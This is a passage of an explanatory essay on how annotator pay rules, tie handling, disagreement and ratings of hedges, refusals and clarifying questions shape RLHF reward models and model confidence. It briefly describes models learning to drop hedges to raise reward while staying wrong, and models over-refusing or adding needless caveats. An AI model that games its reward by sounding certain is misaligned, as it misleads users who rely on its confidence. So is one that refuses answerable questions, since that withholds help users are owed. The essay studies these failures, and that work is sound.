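Shah and Zhou tried the rules in nine image, text and speech labelling tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. For each task, 35 people worked under each of three arrangements: ordinary questions with a fixed payment per right answer, questions with a skip option, and questions with several confidence levels. Workers with a skip option or confidence levels made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, for similar or lower total pay. Skipping left fewer answers to combine, but after a majority vote the skip option still usually gave fewer errors than the ordinary arrangement, often half as many or fewer. The ordinary arrangement lacked both the skip button and the new pay rule, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the pay. Shah and Zhou doubted that workers would fully understand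 the rule after seeing it for a few minutes, and they didn't expect moderate changes in the amounts to make much difference.

### Workers who dislike losing money

The calculation above assumes that workers maximise their average pay. Geng, Li and Varshney (2019), in *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers*, doubt this. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain and misjudge probabilities. Under the multiplying rule, every answer puts the pay so far at risk. Geng and colleagues calculate that a worker with confidence t will answer only if

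t / (1 − t) > (βT / (1 − T))^(δ/α)

Here β is how much more a loss matters to the worker than an equal gain, δ reflects how quickly the value of extra money falls, and α measures how far the worker distorts probabilities. If all three equal 1, the worker answers when t is above T, as Shah and Zhou intended.

Experiments by Tversky and others put the average β at 2.25. With 10 cents at stake and T = 1/2, a worker can gain or lose 10 cents, but the loss feels like 22.5 cents. This alone raises the confidence the worker needs to answer from 50% to 69%. With the average values of δ (0.88) and α (0.69) included, the formula puts that confidence at about 74%. A worker who is 70% sure would therefore skip the question, although the employer wanted an answer.

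Shah and Zhou had anticipated a related objection, that workers dislike risk. They replied that each task takes minutes and pays a few tens of cents, and that people do tens or hundreds a day, so their hourly earnings soon settle near the average. This addresses the worry about unpredictable income, but it is a weaker answer to prospect theory, in which people react to each loss as it comes. Geng and colleagues, however, only simulated workers, using values from other experiments, and did not test their prediction of 74% on annotators. In some of their simulations, a crowd with these biases classified objects more accurately than a perfectly rational one.

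An employer could compensate by lowering the threshold T. By the same formula, a worker with average loss aversion would answer when more than 50% confident if T were about 31%, which means multiplying the pay by 3.25 for each right answer. But people differ in how much they dislike losses, so a single multiplier would still cause some workers to skip too often and others to guess too often. A skip shows that a worker's confidence was below some level, but the employer can't be certain what that level was.

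A bigger obstacle for RLHF is that the rule needs test questions with one correct answer. An employer can check who wrote a paper, but two good explanations of a poem may have no correct ranking. Menick and colleagues used their own judgements instead. They admitted annotators to their main pool if the annotators' choices matched their own at least 85% of the time, not counting ties. This selects people who agree with the researchers when they state a preference, but it doesn't directly reward them for marking a tie when appropriate.

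### What a tie does to the scores

The standard reward model predicts only which reply wins, so developers must decide what to do with a tie. Menick and colleagues trained theirs to give each answer in a tied pair a 50% chance of winning. The loss for such a pair is the average of the losses for the two possible choices:

loss = −½ ln P(A preferred to B) − ½ ln P(B preferred to A)

In the earlier example, where the guess scored 1.5 and "I don't know" scored 0.5, a tie label gives a loss of 0.81, the average of 0.31 and 1.31. With equal scores, both probabilities would be 50% and the loss would be 0.69, the lowest possible for a tie. Training therefore lowers the guess's score and raises the abstention's until they are equal, unless labels on similar pairs favor one answer.

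Other treatments give different scores. Suppose 100 annotators compare the guess with the abstention, and 30 prefer the guess, 10 prefer "I don't know" and 60 can't decide. The last column of the table assumes, as before, a penalty weight of 0.2 and even starting odds.

| Treatment of the 60 undecided annotators | Share of labels favouring the guess | Score difference | How often the trained model guesses |
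|---|---|---|---|
| They mark ties, trained as 50/50 | 60% | 0.41 | 88% |
| They must choose, and split evenly | 60% | 0.41 | 88% |
| They must choose, and 40 pick the guess | 70% | 0.85 | 99% |
| They mark ties, and developers drop them | 75% | 1.10 | 99.6% |
| Developers drop the ties and keep only the winner of the vote | 100% | No upper limit | Almost always |

Forcing undecided annotators to choose doesn't distort the average if they choose at random, as Liu and colleagues assume in their analysis. That assumption is doubtful when one reply confidently gives a name and the other is "I don't know", because annotators looking for a reason to choose may pick the reply that seems more helpful. The reward model then can't distinguish a choice made for this weak reason from one made by an annotator who knew the facts.

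Taking a majority vote removes the most information. If developers ignore ties, the guess wins by 30 votes to 10, and the label the reward model receives doesn't reflect the other 70 annotators. The loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, so only the limits of training keep the difference from growing further. If developers count ties as votes, "tie" wins with 60. Training then pushes the two scores toward each other, and the 30 to 10 preference for the guess is lost. GopherCite's training data also went through a majority vote, so its 50/50 targets recorded doubt only where "tie" was the final label.

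A different formula can treat a tie as an outcome of its own. Liu and colleagues propose a 1967 extension of the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B − ln θ)

The probability that annotators prefer B has the same form with A and B exchanged, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The number θ controls how common ties are. If θ is 1, ties never happen and the formula becomes the ordinary one. If θ is 4.6, annotators facing two replies with equal scores mark a tie 64% of the time.

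Liu and colleagues proved that if people follow this formula, forcing them to choose makes the reward model underestimate how much better one reply is than the other. The 100 annotators above fit the formula with θ at about 4.6 and a score difference of 0.68, but forcing them to choose would give a difference of 0.41 if the ties split evenly. The error can't exceed the logarithm of (1 + θ²) / 2θ, which is about 0.88 here, but this limit is large compared with many of the differences that reward models learn. For datasets without ties, Liu and colleagues correct the scores by adjusting the training loss, much as Llama 2's developers required a larger score difference when annotators reported a stronger preference.

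The tie-aware formula doesn't always make abstention more likely. With a difference of 0.68, the trained model would guess 97% of the time, compared with 88% when ties count as 50/50. The formula assumes that annotators mark a tie because the replies are close in quality. If the 60 undecided annotators didn't know who wrote the paper, their ties are no evidence that the guess and the abstention are equally good. The 40 who made a choice may know more, and dropping the ties could then give a better estimate of quality, but the scores wouldn't show that most annotators couldn't judge.

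Evidence from training is limited. Liu and colleagues found that models trained with the tie-aware formula outperformed those trained with the ordinary one, but the ties came from language models because datasets with ties marked by humans were scarce. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on generating video, reports that an ordinary reward model often gave tied pairs sizeable score differences. A tie-aware loss brought those differences close to zero while keeping differences large where one video clearly won. This supports the mechanism, although judging videos is very different from judging whether an answer is true.

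### When annotators disagree with each other

A 50/50 target also mixes up two situations. Two annotators may both mark a tie because neither has a preference, or one may strongly prefer the guess while the other strongly prefers "I don't know". In the second situation neither annotator has any doubt, but their labels still average to 50/50. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied how often the second situation occurs and how reward models handle it.

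They obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had been released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies, each judged by four annotators, who could mark a tie or say that one reply was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators scoring each reply from 1 to 5. Its public version had also left out the pairs on which annotators disagreed most, so the training data showed more agreement than there was.

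Annotators preferred opposite replies in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone marked a tie or only a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, each reply had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better. Annotators recorded their judgements in different ways for the two datasets, so the difference between 39% and 24% may come from the interface as well as from the replies or the annotators.

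To find the causes, the researchers read 100 of these pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
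| The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
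| Errors and invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between annotators reflects differences in what people want from a reply, and that developers are wrong to treat it as random error. For example, annotators may disagree when a prompt is underspecified. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", in one reply the model described itself as a database server, and in the other it produced a command prompt and waited for input. Both replies follow a reasonable reading of the prompt, so annotators who choose different ones may both be right. Their disagreement is a sign that the model could have asked what the user meant.

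Refusals are harder to interpret because most of those in the table concern safety. The category closest to abstention, refusing because the model can't do the task, makes up 4% of the sample from each dataset. In one case, the user asked "Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??" One reply said the expression was impossible to evaluate, while the other offered an interpretation. Annotators disagreed about which was better, although the question is easy to answer if "s3v3n" is read as seven. Each sample has only 50 pairs, so 4% is two pairs, too few to show how annotators generally judge abstention.

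### Decisive scores on undecided pairs

Zhang and colleagues next trained ordinary reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They trained one version on the majority's label for each pair and another on every annotator's label. For 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, they calculated the probability the reward model gave to the reply it scored higher. They also tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a larger, well-regarded reward model from 2024.

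| Reward model and test set | Pairs with an agreed winner | Pairs that most annotators called a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, MultiPref | 79% | 66% |
| All labels, MultiPref | 67% | 58% |
| Majority labels, HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% |
| All labels, HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% |
| Skywork, MultiPref | 84% | 76% |

An ideal reward model would show 50% in the last column. That is also the lowest possible figure, because the calculation always uses the reply with the higher score, so even small random errors raise the average. Skywork's 76% is well above what small errors would produce. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the corresponding score difference of about 1.15 would lead reinforcement learning to multiply the odds of the higher-scoring reply over the other by more than 300. The final model could then almost always choose the same reply where most annotators saw no difference.

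Training on every label reduced the score differences on ties, but it also reduced them on pairs with a clear winner. The reward models' score differences were about as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, so a developer can't find the disputed pairs by looking for small differences. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random pair with strong disagreement as more disputed than a random pair with agreement. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance, and training on every label didn't help.

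### Scores with a spread

The researchers' remedy was a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. In their main version, the scores follow a normal distribution whose mean reflects how good annotators find the reply on average and whose variance reflects how much they differ. The difference between two replies' scores then has a distribution too. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The area under the curve in each region is the predicted share of annotators who would give that label, and training brings these predictions closer to the actual shares.

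Two pairs with the same mean difference can now look quite different. For example, both means could be zero, while the standard deviation is 0.5 for one pair and 2 for the other.

| Predicted label | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | Under 1% | 23% |
| A slightly better | 16% | 17% |
| Tie | 68% | 20% |
| B slightly better | 16% | 17% |
| B significantly better | Under 1% | 23% |

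Most annotators are indifferent between the responses in the first pair, while almost half have a strong preference in the second but disagree about which response is better. An ordinary reward model could only give the two responses in each pair equal rewards.

On MultiPref, this method raised AUROC from 0.46 for the ordinary model trained on majority labels to 0.62. Both models predicted which reply an annotator would prefer with 66% accuracy. On HelpSteer2, AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.58. Another version, which predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 there but was slightly less accurate about preferences (66% compared with 68%). An older distributional method that ignored ties and the strength of preferences was much less accurate, at 53% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2. It also treated the scores of the two replies as independent, so ties may not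 explain the whole gap.

An AUROC of 0.62 means the method would rank the wrong pair as more disputed 38 times in 100. That may be enough to pick out prompts for a person to review, but it is a poor basis for deciding automatically when a model should ask a question. Zhang and colleagues suggest developers remove disputed pairs during reinforcement learning or handle them separately. They did not train a language model this way, so their results don't show whether doing so would make a model abstain or ask for clarification more appropriately.

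In a test of automatic evaluation, one language model judged the replies of others. It picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed about which reply was better, and in 73% of the pairs where they agreed on a winner. On a set of underspecified prompts, it gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to replies that covered several interpretations of the prompt and 6.9 to replies that asked the user to clarify.

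The researchers then used their distributional model to predict which prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, had the most divisive replies. Eight of the top 50 prompts were underspecified. At least one model asked for clarification on six of these, and its reply lost on five of those six. The sample is tiny and the models date from 2024, but a developer who chose models by these scores would have favoured those that answered without asking. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping disputed prompts out of general benchmarks.

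### What a tie leaves out

Even a reward model that reproduced every tie would not learn from ties alone when to abstain. A preference label compares only the replies the annotator saw. If one reply wrongly names Jacob Devlin as the author and the other names a different wrong author, a careful annotator will mark a tie because both are bad. Training then gives the two wrong names equal scores. The label contains no comparison with "I don't know", so those scores could end up above or below the score for abstaining.

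GopherCite's interface recorded whether tied answers were both good or both bad, but the training target for a tie was 50/50 either way. Its reward model could still learn the difference because Menick and colleagues also trained it to predict whether each answer was both plausible and supported. They could then have the system reply "I don't know" when the best answer's score was too low. HelpSteer2's separate scores preserve similar information if developers train on the scores themselves. Two replies that both score 1 are tied, as are two that both score 5, but only the first pair suggests that the model should have done something else.

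Low scores for both replies don't show what the model should have said instead, which might be a correct answer, a clarifying question or an abstention. In the running example from HH-RLHF, both replies were clarifying questions, so a tie between them wouldn't teach the model to ask more or less often. If two names are tied because the annotator has never heard of the paper, the model may still be able to answer correctly that Kadavath wrote it, and training it to abstain would lose that answer.

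A tie between the answer "Jacob Devlin" and the abstention "I don't know" is hard to interpret. The annotator may not know whether the name is right, or may know that it is wrong and find "I don't know" just as useless. An annotator who knows the name is wrong and values honesty would prefer the abstention, and only labels with that preference train the reward model to score the abstention above the guess.

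## How raters score hedges, refusals and clarifying questions

Two papers give opposite accounts of how annotators score hedged answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) concluded that annotators mark hedges down, which would teach models to hide doubt. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) suspected that their annotators marked hedges up, and that InstructGPT hedged too much partly for this reason. Such feedback would teach models to express doubt even about easy questions.

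### The evidence on each side

Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets for words of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and words of certainty, such as "I'm certain". Words of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also preferred plain texts to emphatic ones by 9%.

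The researchers then tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on these datasets. They asked for the capital of a country and had the model score different openings of a reply. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

The evidence from InstructGPT is less formal. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes answered a simple question by saying that it had no single answer and listing several, even when the context made one answer fairly clear. They had told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favor hedges as a result. They didn't report how often this happened, or train a second model without the instruction.

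The difference in Zhou and colleagues' datasets is statistically significant but small. Among 10,000 pairs, 502 rejected texts and 447 chosen ones would contain words of doubt, so a text with such words was the rejected one about 53% of the time. For words of certainty the figure is 52%. A word search also can't distinguish doubt from politeness. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review of how people and models express doubt, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) give the example "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", where a speaker may hedge only to be polite. One of the four datasets also has "Synthetic" in its title, so its preferences may not come from people.

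The reward model's scores look more dramatic, but they are hard to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged replies means that annotators would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, and no preference in the datasets is that lopsided. One possible reason is that the researchers scored fragments that stopped at "I think it's", before naming any city, whereas annotators normally compare whole replies. Plain openings also outscored emphatic ones by more than half as much, so the reward model seems to have penalized any comment on confidence, and doubt most of all. These scores come from only one small reward model from before 2024.

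For their third piece of evidence, Zhou and colleagues compared models from successive stages of training in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Those trained with RLHF used more words of certainty than of doubt, while models from earlier stages did the reverse. InstructGPT also came from GPT-3, so the same family seems to have hedged both too much and too little. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two papers describe different behaviour. A model can list four possible answers to an easy question without writing "I'm not sure", and Zhou and colleagues' word search would count that reply as unhedged.

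### What annotators were told to reward

Annotators' instructions could explain much of the remaining difference. An annotator told to reward humility has a reason to choose "possibly Jacob Devlin" over "Jacob Devlin", while one told only to choose the better answer may find the hedge unhelpful.

The change in annotators' choices need not be large. Suppose two replies give the same answer, one plainly and one with a hedge, and the model starts out using both equally often. With the penalty weight of 0.2 used in earlier examples, reinforcement learning would have these effects:

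| Annotators who choose the hedged reply | How often the trained model hedges |
|---|---|
| 45% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 73% |
| 60% | 88% |

A single sentence in the guidelines could plausibly shift annotators' preference for hedged answers by ten points. If the shift applied to every kind of question, the model would learn to hedge about the capital of France as readily as about an obscure paper. To avoid this, annotators must reward hedges where there is reason to doubt the model's answer and penalise them elsewhere, which is difficult if they don't know the answer.

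For *MetaFaith* (2025), annotators compared two versions of an assistant by reading three answers from each to the same question. They were told that any of the three could have been the official reply, and that correctness should not affect their judgement. If one version confidently names three different authors for the same paper, even an annotator who has never heard of the paper can see that the confidence is misplaced. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) used similar instructions and also asked whether the expressions of doubt were varied and sounded natural. Such labels reward an assistant for matching its words to its own doubt, not for being right, so a developer would have to combine them with some measure of accuracy.

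Demonstrations also shape how a model expresses doubt. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers of certainty and doubt in 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets. Markers of certainty were more common in all but Tülu 3, although many of the markers were ambiguous.

### Hedged answers are more often wrong

Annotators might also reject hedged answers because many of them are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for their unhedged answers.

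That difference alone could produce a larger penalty than the one Zhou and colleagues found. Suppose an annotator ignores hedges, always picks the right answer when only one of the two is right, and otherwise picks at random. If errors are independent, only the plain answer is right in 38% of pairs and only the hedged answer in 14%. The annotator splits the other 48% evenly, so the hedged answer wins 38% of the time overall. The comparison is rough, because the preference datasets are older and include summaries and conversations as well as factual questions. Still, counts of chosen and rejected texts can't establish a bias against hedging. Researchers have to change the wording while keeping the answer the same to test for one.

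### Holding the answer fixed

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether hedges affect how accurately people judge answers to factual questions. GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to existing answers, and people checked that the results read naturally. Nine annotators then compared answers with a reference answer and judged whether they were correct. Three saw 100 plain answers, three saw 100 hedged ones, and three saw emphatic ones. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% for hedged ones, a difference of about one judgement in 300.

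People without a reference answer respond differently to hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants judged statements by an AI partner. When the researchers put hedges on exactly the wrong statements, acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct statements barely changed. When the partner instead hedged according to its own measured uncertainty, it hedged 29 wrong statements and 13 correct ones. Participants rated the correctness of those 13 at 59 out of 100, compared with 82 when the partner made them without a hedge. The drop is large, although it is based on only 13 statements.

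Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found the same tendency in longer texts. They told models to write either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and hid this instruction from the crowdworkers who marked errors. Since tone might change the real error rate, the researchers also marked a sample themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not an unbiased standard, and their instruction changed more than a few hedging words.

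The most likely explanation for these results is that people treat a hedge as a sign that an answer they can't check is wrong. This is sensible for a user, because hedged answers are wrong more often, but it causes problems in preference labels. If an annotator marks down the wrong answer "possibly Jacob Devlin" because of the hedge but accepts "Jacob Devlin", the model can raise its score by deleting "possibly" without correcting the answer. Giving annotators a reference answer, where one exists, removes the need to rely on tone.

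Even with a reference, an annotator may prefer the plain version of a correct answer because it is shorter and more useful. The experiment with nine annotators wouldn't have detected this, because they judged whether answers were correct, not which were better. Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality scores, which rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). They note that assertiveness could raise the scores, but good texts could also seem more assertive.

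### How users read a plain statement

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that when a model drops its hedges, users lose a cue for deciding whether to rely on it. The researchers showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm sure it's". The city's name was missing, so participants had to decide from the wording alone whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later.

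Participants relied on answers with emphatic openings 89% of the time, plain openings 86% and hedged openings about 10%. An answer with no stated confidence therefore sounds nearly as sure as one stated with certainty. Participants relied on answers beginning "I'm fairly confident it's" 72% of the time, "I believe it's" 64% and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4%.

Ratings of confidence show a similar order. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) lists sample sentences with five annotators' estimates of how confident each sounds. A plain claim about where two people first met had an average estimate of 78 out of 100, and a sentence beginning "I'm positive" averaged 90. "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" averaged 55, with individual estimates from 45 to 65. Annotators who read the same hedge differently may also disagree about whether it suits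 the answer.

In a second part of the experiment, new participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether the agent had been right. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. When the agent hedged only its wrong answers, people made the right choice 97% of the time. In another group, the agent gave five wrong answers with great confidence during the first 20 rounds. These participants chose correctly in 76% of the misleading rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, even though the agent's wording had become reliable. A third group saw five correct answers with needless hedges. They scored lower at first (66%) but reached 98% afterwards. These figures are approximate because each group had only 25 people, but they suggest that users recover more easily from an agent's excessive doubt than from its false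 confidence.

### Refusals and "I don't know"

A refusal gives annotators less to judge than a hedge does, because it contains no answer. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers score outputs from 1 to 5 and another mark ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other error, and much more than a factual mistake. Part of the reason may be that refusals take less effort to spot than factual errors, which take time to check. Annotators agreed closely about what was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less about factual errors (0.64). The tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, which a model rarely has good reason to refuse.

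Users also tend to vote against refusals. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write a prompt and compare replies from two models, whose names are hidden until after the vote. Visitors can vote for either reply, call a tie or say that both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons and found that replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary replies. Ordinary replies won less than half the time because many votes did not favour either reply.

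Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that this comparison makes no causal adjustment. Prompts that provoke refusals differ from other prompts, and so may the people who write them. Kireyev's study relies on the fact that a model may refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one, partly by chance. In logs of real conversations, mostly with models from 2023 and 2024, a refusal made users less likely to send another message in 7 of the 13 cases with enough data, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Refusals therefore seem to discourage further messages for some models and groups of users, but not for all.

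Kireyev's logs cover prompts that a moderation system flagged as risky, and Pasch's 8% concerns ethical refusals, so both are better evidence about safety refusals than about abstention. A user who wanted help with something forbidden may vote against a refusal out of annoyance at the rule. The wording of a refusal also matters. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), another study of safety refusals, people reacted worst to a flat refusal and least badly to partial help.

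The best evidence on abstention comes from *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 599 people each saw 18 exchanges in which an AI system gave true or false answers. For most participants, the system also sometimes said it was unable to answer. People were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied when the system said it was unable to answer. The true and false answers addressed the same questions, so the topic could not explain the difference between their ratings.

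Participants preferred false answers to no answer, even though on average they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. A model trained on satisfaction ratings like these would learn to guess instead of abstaining. Giving a reason for abstaining, such as a lack of relevant information, made people more satisfied with abstentions when these were rare, but not when they were frequent. People rated the answers of a system that sometimes abstained as no more accurate than those of a system that never did.

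An important limit of this result is that the questions came from a benchmark with known answers, so every "unable to answer" response withheld an answer the user could have been given. Participants were therefore rating over-abstention. They might be more forgiving when nobody could answer the question, or when a wrong answer would harm them. Participants also rated their satisfaction before they could act on a false answer and regret it.

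### Judging a clarifying question by what follows

Clarifying questions have a similar timing problem because their benefit comes one turn later. An annotator who compares "2006" with "Which *Casino Royale* do you mean?" sees a finished answer beside an unfinished one. If the annotator was thinking of the 2006 film, the question seems unnecessary. In the small WildBench sample described earlier, replies that asked for clarification lost on five of six prompts.

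In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) blame this way of labelling, in which annotators see only the conversation so far. Their method extends the conversation before assigning the label. A simulated user with one interpretation of the original question in mind replies to the clarifying question, the model answers, and the label depends on whether that answer is the one the user wanted. They repeat this for the different interpretations.

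Suppose 60% of users who ask about *Casino Royale* mean the 2006 film and 40% mean the 1967 one. Answering "2006" at once satisfies 60% of them. If the model asks which film they mean and then answers correctly 95% of the time, it satisfies 95%. If the extra turn lowers satisfaction by 10 points, asking scores 85, which is still better than 60. But if 95% of the people who ask when a Harry Potter film came out want the cinema release date, answering at once scores 95 and asking still scores 85. Labels based on the next turn can therefore teach a model when to ask a clarifying question and when not to.

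Zhang, Knox and Choi tested the method on factual questions that several annotators had answered. It improved F1, measured against the answers to the different readings, by about 5% over training on ordinary labels. In a version where the model could also answer directly, its decisions about when to ask became about 3% more accurate. These gains are modest, and the method relies on simulated users who know what they meant and reply helpfully, whereas real users may ignore the question or leave. It also suits questions with a checkable answer for each reading better than open-ended requests, such as writing a poem.

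The model can also state its assumption and answer ("If you mean the 2006 film, it came out in November 2006"). This takes no extra turn and lets the user correct a wrong guess. Current models seldom do it. *Wrong with Confidence* tested them on prompts that left out what the question referred to. Of 471 replies that attempted an answer, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context first, and 52% of the attempted answers were wrong. Wrong answers to these prompts contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to complete prompts, so the wording gave users little warning.

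### When AI judges replace annotators

Developers and researchers often have a language model compare replies, because it costs less than paying people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* gave five such judges the same kind of task as the nine human annotators. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a reply, and decided whether the reply was correct. The table shows how often the judges were right about 1,000 replies from GPT-4, of which 844 were correct.

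| AI judge | Correct answers accepted: plain | Correct answers accepted: hedged | Wrong answers rejected: plain | Wrong answers rejected: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 48% | 47% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B | 95% | 92% | 68% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 83% | 77% | 85% | 90% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 87% | 89% | 92% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 74% | 82% | 89% |

Four of the five judges became harsher when the answer contained a hedge. They caught more wrong answers, but only because they rejected more answers of every kind. GPT-4-turbo became slightly more lenient. The larger Llama model was affected much less than the smaller one, but GPT-4o rejected about a fifth of the correct hedged answers that it had accepted without the hedge. Unlike the people in the earlier experiments, these judges were given the reference answer, so not knowing the answer can't explain their errors.

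Hedges can reverse a judge's ranking of two models. When Llama-3-70B compared replies from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, it preferred the stronger model's 59% of the time, but only 23% of the time after the researchers added hedges to them. A developer who chose between models this way would pick the weaker one because it expressed no doubt. All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

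Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users did. He found no such difference for technical refusals, such as "I can't answer because I lack real-time data". Replacing people with AI judges could therefore make a model more likely to refuse on safety grounds but no more likely to admit that it doesn't know. If the judges were also biased against hedges, the model would become less likely to express partial doubt.

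### What developers say they want

Developers' published rules for their models call for more selective behavior than these ratings reward. In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also instructed models to ask a clarifying question in live conversation when a request is markedly unclear. Versions from 2025 add a rule of thumb that a model should mention its uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does.

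Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant, and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty. It also criticises needless caveats and asking more clarifying questions than a simple task requires. These standards would fault both InstructGPT's lists of possible answers and the unhedged guesses that users mistake for certainty.

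Turning such rules into labels takes more than an order of preference. Suppose the five outcomes in OpenAI's ranking are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model has probability p of being right. A plain answer scores 4p on average, a hedged answer 1 + 2p and an abstention 2. All three score the same at p = 50%. The plain answer scores best above 50% and the abstention scores best below it, so a model would never gain by hedging, even though the ranking places hedges sensibly.

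Hedging is worthwhile only if a confident error is penalized much more than a hedged one. Suppose the values are instead 1 for a plain correct answer, 0.8 for a hedged correct answer, 0 for abstaining, −0.5 for a hedged error and −2 for a plain error. If p is the probability of being correct, a plain answer has an expected value of 3p − 2 and a hedged one 1.3p − 0.5, so the model should abstain below about 38%, hedge between 38% and 88%, and answer plainly above that. Both sets of values follow the published order, so an annotator who knows only the order can't tell which of these policies the developer wants.

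To apply the ranking, an annotator also needs to know whether the answer is right. An annotator who knows that Jacob Devlin did not write the paper will place "possibly Jacob Devlin" below "I don't know" and above a plain "Jacob Devlin". Without that knowledge, the annotator would have to estimate how likely the model was to be right, and a single reply gives little evidence of that.

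## Labels for what the model does not know

A person who writes or rates an answer works from their own knowledge, which may not match the model's. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) gave this mismatch as one reason the model made things up. OpenAI wrote that human demonstrations mislead a model because "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows", not on what the human writer knows.

### Two ways to mislead a model

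Suppose an annotator knows that Saurav Kadavath is the first author of "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" and writes a demonstration that names him. If the model already has this fact stored, it learns to state it when asked. If not, it may memorise this one name, but it also learns to answer questions about authors with a name whether or not it has one stored. It will then make up an author when a user asks about another obscure paper.

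Suppose the annotator has never heard of the paper and writes "I don't know". That answer is honest, and it is a good one for a model that also lacks the fact. But a model that could have named Kadavath learns from it to decline a question it can answer.

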